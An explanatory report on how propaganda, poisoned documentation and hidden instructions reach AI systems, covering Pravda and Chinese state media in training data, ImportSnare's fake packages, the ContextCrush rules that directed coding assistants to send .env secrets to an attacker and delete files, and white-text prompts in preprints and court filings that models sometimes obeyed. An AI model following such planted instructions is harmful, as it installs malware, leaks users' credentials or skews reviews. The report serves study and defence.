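Newer tests also give very different rates. The British think tank Demos tested five models in English, French and German on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation set up by the founder of the Wagner mercenary group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the material came from a sanctioned organisation, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

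In *AI Manipulation*, Demos co-author Carl Miller calls the five models "frontier", but they included two small models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2. OpenAI replied that it had since retired GPT-4.1 Mini, which was available only to developers.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics where it had already found a data void. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers.

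| Test | Questions | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 Pravda stories, three kinds of prompt | 10 | 33% repeated the false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 neutral questions, 10 of them obscure | 4 | 5% supported the false claim |
| Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | 5 | 16.6% endorsed the claim or gave it legitimacy |
| GDI | Contested topics with a known data void | 2 | 70–71% repeated a contested or false claim |

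GDI's rate is the highest partly because GDI chose only the hardest topics and counted contested claims as well as false ones. The rate is good evidence that data voids remain a weakness, and not just in small or retired models, but it doesn't estimate how often Claude repeats propaganda in general.

Chatbots may cite openly state-controlled outlets more often than they cite Pravda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue gave four chatbots 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, and nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled media, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. The institute has also found that popular models rarely cite Pravda.

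The language of the question also affects how often AI systems cite state-controlled media. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared answers about the same countries in English and in each country's own language. State-controlled media received 6.0% of the citations in English and 16.7% in the local language.

### Propaganda in web crawls

A developer can't easily remove a page from a finished model the way a search company can remove a site from its results. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) therefore looked for propaganda in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

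The DFRLab writes that this material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Even if all 40,000 pages came from one crawl of roughly two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it before developers filtered it. The group also cites the 250-document result, which was about trigger phrases rather than beliefs.

The group's other tests show that propagandists can't count on a model reproducing their material. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Completing a memorised article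 also doesn't show that a chatbot would present the article's claims as true.

Pravda itself was beyond the reach of this test. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

### When the publisher is the state

Governments also publish propaganda under their own names, and the evidence that this affects models is much better. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state-coordinated media, which they define as news that the state scripts or curates. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

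They then searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus, for pages that shared long runs of text with those articles. They scored each pair by the five-word sequences the two had in common. If two articles each contain 500 different sequences and share 100 of them, the score is

100 ÷ √(500 × 500) = 0.2

The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match and found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

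*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, says state media content is 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure includes copied state text but, for Wikipedia, counts only pages on its own site. When the researchers searched for copied text from both, the ratio was 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the state's wording from other pages that had copied it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) addresses a similar problem by also filtering Russian-language data by topic. It argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so even pages with no link to the state are one-sided.

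Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had trained on this material by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state's phrases nearly exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the corpus. Co-author Solomon Messing reports on the solomonmg blog that current models complete far more of the state's phrases.

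### Training on scripted news

To test whether such text in a training corpus changes a model's answers, the team continued training copies of Llama 2 13B, an older open model whose training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. A judging model then compared each copy's answers about China with those of the original model.

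After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, whereas an unchanged model would do so about 50% of the time. Before the extra training, Llama's answer in Chinese was that China was an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer was that China was a democratic country.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. This comparison separates the effect of the state's scripts from the general effect of training on more Chinese text. The size of the effect is a poor guide to commercial models, though, because Llama was trained on the propaganda last, and text from late in training tends to influence models more.

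### Language and press freedom

If state media shape commercial models, the models' answers should favour a government more when the question is in that government's language. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers to hide which language each question had been asked in, and had nine people compare them. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, about the same as guessing.

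The team then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable to its government the answers in its main language were, compared with answers in English. Messing repeated the comparison on current models with 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

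This doesn't prove that propaganda is the cause, because countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The pattern disappeared when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so those languages don't simply make models more positive about every government. But censorship could also produce the pattern, because a model trained on text without criticism of a president may praise the president even if the state has published nothing.

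Independent media are also withdrawing from training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. (The rest came from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.) The sharp rise since 2024 came mainly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. State media of both kinds also fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages, so the share of the whole crawl that came from state-controlled outlets hardly changed:

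2013: 0.39 × 0.36% = 0.14%

2025: 0.93 × 0.19% = 0.18%

The risk is greater in languages with little other text. State media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in the crawls and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and well over half of those state media pages come from state-controlled outlets. The researchers now label the US-funded Radio Free Asia as state-controlled, so these figures don't measure the influence of Beijing or Minsk alone.

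Li and colleagues also tested retrieval, using questions about disputed territories. When a model retrieved a country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language outlets that governments run for foreign audiences had the strongest effect.

### Proving that AI was the target

Waight and colleagues believe China's influence on models has so far been unintentional. The government wrote its scripts for Chinese newspaper readers, and the scripts ended up in the models' training data along with other text.

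Pravda's purpose is harder to judge. NewsGuard says it has "confirmed" that the network deliberately targets chatbots, and quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But his speech doesn't establish the network's plan. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) quotes another remark, in which Dougan called for training AI models "from the Russian perspective". A government could do that by building its own model, without planting text for others to collect.

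The rest of the evidence also has other explanations. A directory of pages helps ordinary search engines as much as AI crawlers. The network could be publishing so much for so few readers because a contractor is paid by volume or, as *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* notes, because its operators want to look influential to Western observers. The network began several months before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots probably weren't its original target, though its operators may have changed their aims since.

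Some kinds of evidence would be much harder to explain away:

- plans, contracts or internal messages that name AI systems as the audience
- pages that show crawlers text which human visitors don't see
- publication timed to a crawl or a Wikipedia dump instead of the news
- records of operators questioning chatbots and rewriting pages until the answers change

Bloomberg's *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a different Russian operation, based on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian firm. The documents set out "Project 2026", a plan to use Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to shape how people and chatbots understand politics. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* notes that Alyukov and colleagues ran their tests fourteen months before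 the leak.

The documents show what the firm intended but not whether it succeeded, and the firm had reason to promise more than it could deliver because it was pitching for government money. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that summarised the story, the firm planned about 200,000 pages for Germany. It also built at least three imitation Wikipedias for Armenia, which the hosting company later blocked.

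The Israeli government is also under suspicion. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. Publishing that quickly makes little sense if the intended readers are human, but the contract's terms would be better evidence of what the government was paying for.

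The DFRLab checked sites belonging to Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media under other names. Many of the sites load their articles with code that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive had saved empty pages. This is some evidence that the firms weren't trying to get the articles into training data, because if they had been, they would probably have checked that a crawler could read them.

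## Poisoned software documentation, registries and technical standards

A false line in a software manual may do harm without persuading anyone, unlike propaganda in a chatbot's answer, which has to persuade a reader first. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, can read the line, install the package it names and run that package's code while the developer is doing something else.

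A package is a bundle of code that other people can reuse. A Python programmer who wants to draw a chart will usually install matplotlib from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. JavaScript programmers use a similar registry, npm. Almost anyone can upload a package to either registry under an unused name, and installing a package can immediately run its author's code.

Manuals are hard to screen for planted instructions because they are full of genuine ones. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove the installation steps, which are often what an AI agent is looking for.

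The chance that a request ends with a malicious package on the developer's computer is

P(installed) = P(recommended) × P(installed if recommended)

Suppose poisoned documentation causes a model to include a malicious package in 20% of its answers. If one developer in four installs the package without checking, 5% of requests lead to a malicious installation. If an agent installs whatever its code needs, the figure is close to 20%.

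### ImportSnare's fake packages

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) measured how often poisoned documentation leads a model to recommend an attacker's package. Without such documents, models rarely recommend anything but popular packages. When the team asked for a machine-learning package 100 times, DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn every time and GPT-4o chose it 98 times.

The attacker picks a popular library, such as matplotlib, and a name for the malicious package, such as matplotlib_safe. They then add a short string of meaningless text and a code comment to documents about matplotlib. The string brings each document's embedding closer to those of the questions programmers ask, so the retriever ranks the document higher. The comment recommends the malicious package, for example as the more secure choice. The attacker can upload the package later, once they know the documents are working.

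The researchers built their document collections from public code datasets in Python, Rust and JavaScript. They tuned the attack on 80% of their programming questions and tested it on the other 20%, so the attacker never saw the test questions. The retriever gave the model ten documents per question. Each test question was one trial, and the attack succeeded if the model's code imported the attacker's package. The table shows some of the results.

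| Library (attacker's package) | Share of collection poisoned | Poisoned documents among the ten | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (matplotlib_safe) | 0.15% | 7.4 | 67.7% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| pandas (pandas_v2) | 0.21% | 6.9 | 36.0% | 38.4% | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| numpy (cumpy) | 0.17% | 4.8 | 19.4% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| seaborn (seaborn_safe) | 0.03% | 6.3 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
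| scraper, in Rust (rsscraper) | 0.27% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 95.9% |
| uuid, in JavaScript (uuid_safe) | 2.81% | 1.7 | 10.3% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 5.1% |

The paper's abstract reports success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, but only a few combinations of model and fake library name exceeded that rate. Excluding the small Llama model that the team used to build the attack, matplotlib_safe passed 50% on one of six models. For seaborn, only one of five fake names, malware_seaborn, passed 50%, and it did so on two models despite containing the word "malware". The seaborn percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so that test probably had only 15 questions, and a single answer would change the rate by almost seven percentage points.

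A less skilled attacker could also succeed. On GPT-4o mini, a plain comment describing the fake package as more secure, with no ranking string, worked in 19% of the matplotlib trials. For another library, scipy, the plain comment did slightly better than the full attack.

### How much documentation the attacker has to poison

Ye and colleagues stress that the attack can work when only 0.01% of the collection is poisoned. In a test with matplotlib and DeepSeek-V3, success began to rise at about that level. But 0.01% of the whole collection was 3% of the documents that mentioned matplotlib, and those are the ones a poisoned document has to outrank. The same ratio gives a rough idea of the dose in the main test:

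documents mentioning matplotlib = 0.01% ÷ 0.03 ≈ 0.33% of the collection

poisoned share of those documents = 0.15% ÷ 0.33% ≈ 45%

The 27.4% success rate on DeepSeek-V3 therefore required roughly 45% of the material on matplotlib to be poisoned. Programmers have written so much about matplotlib that an attacker would struggle to reach that share on the open web. They might manage it for an obscure library with a dozen pages of documentation, or in a company's own collection.

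The amount of poisoned documentation also explains why retrieving more documents didn't help. About 72% of the documents retrieved for matplotlib were poisoned when the system retrieved five per question, and about 75% when it retrieved 20. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, retrieving more passages did dilute the attack, because the attacker had planted only five.

### Where ImportSnare fails

The attack depends heavily on guessing the right retriever. The researchers tuned the ranking strings on one retriever and tested them on three others, using GPT-4o mini to write the code. The success rate for pandas fell from 36% to 30%, 15% and 1%. For scikit-learn, it fell from 45% to 13% on one retriever and zero on the other two. Ye and colleagues add that commercial systems often re-rank results before passing them to the model, which may weaken the attack further.

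Misspelled package names rarely appeared in the models' answers. Requstss, a real malicious package that imitates the library requests, appeared in one answer from GPT-4o mini and in none from the other five commercial or larger open models. The researchers think the models were correcting the typo. Scammers rely on such misspellings to fool people, but an attacker targeting a model would do better to add a plausible suffix to the real name.

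Success was also low in JavaScript, at 16% or less for every model except the small Llama model. The researchers attribute this to the language's looser ways of loading packages. Another reason may be that only about two of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned, according to their figures.

All these rates measure only how often the models write the line of code that imports the package. The paper assumes that a developer who sees an error about a missing package will install it, but this wasn't tested on any developers. The researchers also got GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, to suggest a malicious package by altering a reference file, though they give no success rate. The other models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

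### ContextCrush

In February 2026, researchers at Noma Labs reported a flaw in Context7, a documentation service run by Upstash. Context7 supplies up-to-date manuals to coding assistants such as Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf through an MCP server, a program that connects AI systems to outside tools and data by a common protocol. The server has more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*.

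Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library on Context7. The registration form had a "Custom Rules" field, where the library's maintainer could tell AI assistants how to use the documentation. Context7 sent these rules to the assistants unchanged. An attacker could therefore register a library, write malicious rules and wait for a developer's assistant to look the library up.

In Noma's demonstration, the rules included instructions for the assistant to find .env files, which often hold passwords and access keys, send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and then delete local files as a supposed clean-up. The developer had only asked about a library. The attack did not require installing anything, because the assistant already had permission to read and delete files and send data.

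The demonstration starts after a developer has asked about the poisoned library, but few people will ask about one that an attacker has just invented. Noma says attackers can make a library look established by inflating its popularity ranking and trust score. This is plausible, but Infosecurity Magazine gives no figures for how often developers would come across such a library or how often their assistants would follow its instructions. It also reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

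Upstash began work the day after Noma's report of 18 February and released a fix on 23 February that cleans up the rules and adds other safeguards. Cleaning up the rules doesn't ensure that the documentation is accurate, so a false recommendation in a code example, as in ImportSnare, could still be delivered as ordinary documentation.

### Genuine manuals that name packages nobody owns

An attacker may not need to write any documentation to exploit it. If a company's manual names a package that doesn't exist, the attacker can register the name so that agents following the manual find the attacker's package. The attacker can also buy a lapsed web domain that the manual still links to.

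Many companies now publish an llms.txt file, a short guide to their website for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files. A plugin had generated two thirds of them, which suggests that many site owners have never read theirs. A few contained prompt injections. webhosting.today's *The File Nobody Watches* (2026) reports that the llms.txt specification has no security provisions and that none of the 110 hosting-industry domains it checked signs the file.

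Researchers at Pandex looked for mistakes in the llms.txt files of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that they checked 6,214 domains and found 120 (1.9%) with files that pointed to an unregistered package or domain. The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when something installed them.

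The first report arrived four minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. One came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen followed. The agents involved included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. The researchers also found one case where someone had already used the trick to spread real malware.

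This is much better evidence than ImportSnare's that agents will actually install a package, because it happened inside real companies. The success rate is unknown, since nobody knows how many agents read the same instructions and did nothing. Tom's Hardware misleadingly describes the researchers as running code "within" an llms.txt file. The files only named the packages that contained the code.

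Language models can invent nonexistent packages as well as try to install them. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes claiming the npm name react-codeshift in January 2026. A model had made up the package, and people had copied its name between sets of agent instructions until it appeared in 237 GitHub repositories, including in a Japanese translation. Agents were soon trying to install Eriksen's empty package.

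### Vulnerability databases and published standards

Coding agents may also consult security advisories, which identify unsafe software versions and often list safer ones. An agent that relied on a false advisory could replace a safe package with a malicious one.

The text of an official vulnerability record can come from a private company, as it did for the Context7 flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) is a page in the National Vulnerability Database, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs on a government domain. The description and the severity score of 6.4 out of 10 came from VulnCheck, a private security company, and the wording is identical to that of VulnCheck's *Context7 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*. NIST had not yet added its own assessment.

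Nothing suggests that the entry is wrong, but a model that gave it extra weight because of the .gov address would really be relying on VulnCheck. Only approved organisations can issue the numbered entries, so an outsider trying to plant text has to convince one of them that a flaw is real. Delay is another weakness, because an agent relying on this entry would not have had the warning until 18 August, almost six months after Upstash had fixed the problem.

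Formal standards go through slower and more public review. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lets anyone post a draft, but a draft becomes an internet standard only after open discussion and approval by a steering group. The published text never changes. NIST publishes drafts of its major guidelines for public comment, and its staff decide what to change. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies vote on each draft. An outsider can't slip a sentence into any of these texts as they could into a Wikipedia article.

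Review is less effective against a trusted participant. In 2014, NIST dropped the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG from its recommendations after press reports that the US National Security Agency had built a weakness into it. A model trained on the earlier guidance would have learned the recommendation from a genuine NIST document, although the dispute itself did not involve AI.

Forging a copy or summary of a standard is far easier than tampering with the standard itself, because it needs nobody's approval. ISO sells most of its standards, so an agent that searches for one may find only other people's summaries, and an attacker can write a summary that recommends an unsafe setting. IETF drafts carry a similar risk because they look much like finished standards and sit on the IETF's own website, although some have had no review. Developers can avoid most forgeries by having the agent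 fetch standards only from the body that issues them and check each document's number and status, but this doesn't protect against errors in the official text.

### Pinned versions, signatures and permission to install

A project can pin its packages by listing the exact version of each one, usually with a hash of its contents. An installer that enforces the list will refuse both matplotlib_safe, which isn't on it, and an altered copy of matplotlib. Pinning doesn't help with choosing a package for the first time, and it fails if the agent can edit the list.

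The list should also record which registry each package comes from. *Skills registry threat models* (2026), which covers add-on instructions for AI agents, explains that an install command often looks in a specialised index first, then silently tries a public registry such as npm or PyPI if it finds nothing. An attacker who has registered the missing name in the public registry can then supply the package. An installer that accepts each package from only one named source would stop with an error instead.

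Pinning also works only if the software checks what it has downloaded. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that the code they received matched it.

A digital signature shows which key holder signed a package and that nobody has altered it since. This helps with updates, because a project can accept a new version of matplotlib if the usual publisher has signed it. But an attacker can sign a malicious package named matplotlib_safe with their own key, and the signature will be valid. Whoever installs a package therefore has to know whose signature to expect, and even then the signature gives no protection if somebody has stolen the publisher's key.

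The remedy that best fits these attacks is to let the agent read any manual to learn how a library works, but have the installer accept package names only from a list that the developers control. If the agent needed an unlisted package, a person would look up the publisher and the project's official site before adding it. That would have stopped Pandex's test packages, provided the person noticed that the name was wrong even though it came from a genuine company's manual.

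Ye and colleagues warn that strict allowlists could make developers even more dependent on a few popular packages. Approving new packages one at a time would reduce that problem but add some delay. Such approval wouldn't have stopped the ContextCrush demonstration, because it installed nothing. Stopping it would have required running the agent without access to password files and without permission to send data to unfamiliar addresses.

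## Hidden instructions in papers, court filings and official-looking pages

In the ContextCrush demonstration, researchers planted commands in a documentation service. Other people have hidden commands in documents, using white or tiny text that readers overlook but models still receive. Researchers have attempted this form of indirect prompt injection in scientific preprints, and a litigant attempted it in motions filed with a US court.

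### Preprints that ask for good reviews

Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints on arXiv contained hidden instructions to any AI tool that a peer reviewer might use. The instructions were to praise the paper, leave out its faults or recommend acceptance. Most of the papers were in computer science. Their lead authors worked in eight countries, at 14 institutions including Peking University, Columbia University and KAIST in South Korea.

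A co-author at KAIST called the practice inappropriate and said the team would withdraw its paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A co-author at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, rejects that defence. Lin argues that a prompt meant to catch such reviewers would ask for something harmless and easy to recognise, such as a review of a different paper. Every request Lin found would have helped the authors.

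Lin found 18 such preprints, one more than the reporters. Seven used exactly the same words, which suggests that authors copied one another. The same searches found none on four other preprint servers. Lin calls the count a lower bound because authors could remove the text before posting a paper. The searches also looked for known phrases, so they would have missed a request in different words. A review published more than a year later, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), still gives the figure as 18. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) had already reported more preprints, found while testing a detector, including one that seemed to be under review at the time.

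### Whether AI reviewers obey

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) tested whether AI reviewers follow such hidden requests by having ten models review 1,000 conference papers, with and without an added sentence praising or condemning the paper. GPT-5 mini gave accepting scores to 54% of the papers without the sentence, 100% with the praise and none with the condemnation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 94%, 100% and 0%. The condemnation is the better test because many models accepted nearly every paper even without the praise. Human reviewers had given accepting scores 43% of the time.

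Three of the models hardly reacted. For more than half the papers, they also gave scores that don't exist on the conference's form, so they may have been bad at following instructions in general.

Keuper's experiment probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The added sentence came just before the paper's text, in the message that normally holds the user's words, so a model could reasonably have treated it as a note from the reviewer.

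In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences, with and without an instruction hidden in the papers. Among the papers that each model rated below 8 out of 10 without the hidden text, the table shows how many rose to 8 or more with it, a score the researchers treat as good enough for acceptance.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
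|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude papers a model had already rated 8 or more, which for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were about 70% of all papers. If those papers kept their scores, the hidden instruction raised the share rated 8 or more from about 70% to about 90%. For GPT-5.4, the share rose from about 6% to 8%, which could be ordinary variation between runs. A conference using the Gemini model would have had trouble telling good papers from bad ones even if nobody had cheated.

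### Conferences set traps of their own

Conferences soon treated the requests as misconduct. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML compares hiding one to offering a reviewer a bribe and says that the ban on AI reviewing is no excuse. Li and colleagues report that another large conference, ICLR, adopted a similar rule for 2026. One author told the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) that a conference had rejected a submission for containing a hidden prompt, although the conference's written policy didn't explicitly forbid such prompts.

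ICML's statement allowed hidden text meant to detect AI reviewing, and in 2026 the organisers themselves put hidden instructions in the PDFs they sent to reviewers, so that a review written with AI would carry a recognisable mark. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 506 reviewers connected to those papers had broken the rules on AI use they had agreed to. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also used hidden prompts that year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist, who objected that a healthy reviewing culture can't treat reviewers as suspects.

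ICML's trap is also the best evidence that hidden instructions work outside the laboratory. Hundreds of people gave a PDF to an AI tool of their choice, and the tool followed the invisible instructions. But the count doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without leaving the mark. Adding a harmless mark is also a smaller request than changing a verdict.

Hidden instructions in papers may soon target a conference's own AI review instead of a reviewer who breaks the rules by using AI. Lin notes that one conference, AAAI, gives every paper an official AI review alongside the human ones, though the AI review doesn't include a score.

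### Two motions on a Connecticut docket

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company without a lawyer, filed a motion in Connecticut's Superior Court. It contained instructions in white 3-point type for any AI model that might review the document. The instructions were to agree with the motion and to help undo a clerk's earlier refusal of the same request. Part of this text also appeared in a second filing.

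The court found the hidden text because the documents seemed to have too much white space, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Judge Walter Spader Jr. ordered Elliott to explain. Elliott hid more text in later filings, including jokes and a link to a cartoon clip, then said the original instructions had been an "audit" of the court's AI systems. Masnick (2026) quotes the messages and explanation at length in *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*.

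Spader did not believe it. In the order of 6 August, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, the judge compared the hidden text to a private communication with the court, which the other side can neither see nor answer. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the reasoning. Connecticut's rules on AI require people to verify a tool's output but don't cover tampering with its input, so Spader relied on the general duty of candour and the court's authority over its own proceedings. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, believe the order is the first US decision to punish an attack of this kind on a court.

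The attack had no chance of working because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. 404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This is weak evidence that the model resisted the instructions, since it might have ruled the same way without them. A fairer test would submit the motion many times with the hidden text and many times without it.

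In the Brazilian case that Spader cited, the court did use AI. In May 2026, a labour court in the state of Pará was processing a worker's claim with a tool called Galileu. TRT-RS's *Galileo* (2026), a notice from the regional labour court that developed the tool, says the tool detected an attempted manipulation in the opening petition and alerted the judge. The court fined two lawyers 10% of the claim, or about R$84,000 based on the R$842,500.87 reported by OAB-MT, a state branch of the Brazilian bar. Spader read that ruling in a translation by Google's Gemini, so even a court that keeps AI away from its filings may use a model to process official documents.

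Elliott's motions were genuine court records. 404 Media downloaded them from the Connecticut courts' website and found the white text still in them. An AI research tool with an allowlist of court websites would have accepted both documents, and a digital signature on the files would have been valid. But the court had not approved their contents, and it kept them on the docket because they were part of the record.

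Outsiders can add documents to other official files too. Bush and Gray point out that US patent law lets a third party add a document to someone else's application file, and that patent examiners search with AI tools. A competitor could plant instructions in a rival's file this way, though the lawyers describe no case of it.

### Six instructions on a page about bins

Web pages can carry hidden text as easily as PDFs. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes one person's test of one home-built system. On 15 September 2026, Saxton briefly published a fake council page about bin collections, which gave the price of a subscription (£52), the price of a second bin (£40) and the collection days. The page also contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden and one in plain view: write a file, run a command, create a task, email private configuration files to a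 stranger, start another agent, and tell the user that the subscription was free.

Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary text. A browser applies a page's styling, which sets the colour, size and position of the words and whether they appear at all. Most AI systems instead use a text extractor, which copies the words and discards the styling, so white text on a white background and paragraphs hidden by the styling look like any other text. The other two instructions didn't reach the model because they were in a comment in the page's code and in an image's description, which the extractor didn't count as page text.

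The planted instructions reach the model in the same input as the user's question and the builder's rules. The model has to work out which parts to obey from the wording and any labels the builder has added.

Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could send email and run commands. Each time, the AI gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted and did not follow them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

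Three clean runs are encouraging, but an attack that works one time in five would still fail three times in a row 51% of the time (0.8³). The instructions were also blatant, since a council would rarely need a reader's configuration files. And the page was on a throwaway address, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have been more likely to follow the instructions on a real council's domain.

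### Comparing the page with its text

If the trouble is that a person and a model read different documents, software can look for the difference. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, does this for PDFs and web pages:

1. It extracts the text in small blocks.
2. It picks out blocks that resemble instructions to an AI system, using a short list of typical phrases.
3. It makes an image of the part of the page where each suspicious block should appear.
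4. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text back into text, on that image.
5. It reports any suspicious words that were in the extracted text but not in the picture.

Because the tool looks for the mismatch, it doesn't need to know how the author hid the text. It caught all 26 test documents that Murray made, which hid text in nine different ways. On 3,402 papers, CVs, theses and other documents, its false alarm rate was about 0.092%, or one in 1,100. The tool saves computation by running OCR only on suspicious blocks, but this means it never checks an instruction that resembles nothing on the list.

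The comparison has to happen before software converts the document to plain text. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and tested several detectors on a sample. PromptGuard, a Meta filter that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the hidden instructions. A detector that also examined how the PDF placed and drew its text caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files (4%).

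If a court received 10,000 filings, ten of which contained hidden instructions, the detector would probably catch all ten, but at that rate it would also flag about 400 innocent filings. PhantomLint's rate would produce about nine false alarms. The two rates come from different kinds of document, so they don't show that PhantomLint is the better tool. With either tool, a staff member would have to check every alarm. Bush and Gray note that some hidden text is legitimate, such as the invisible text layer that makes a scanned page searchable.

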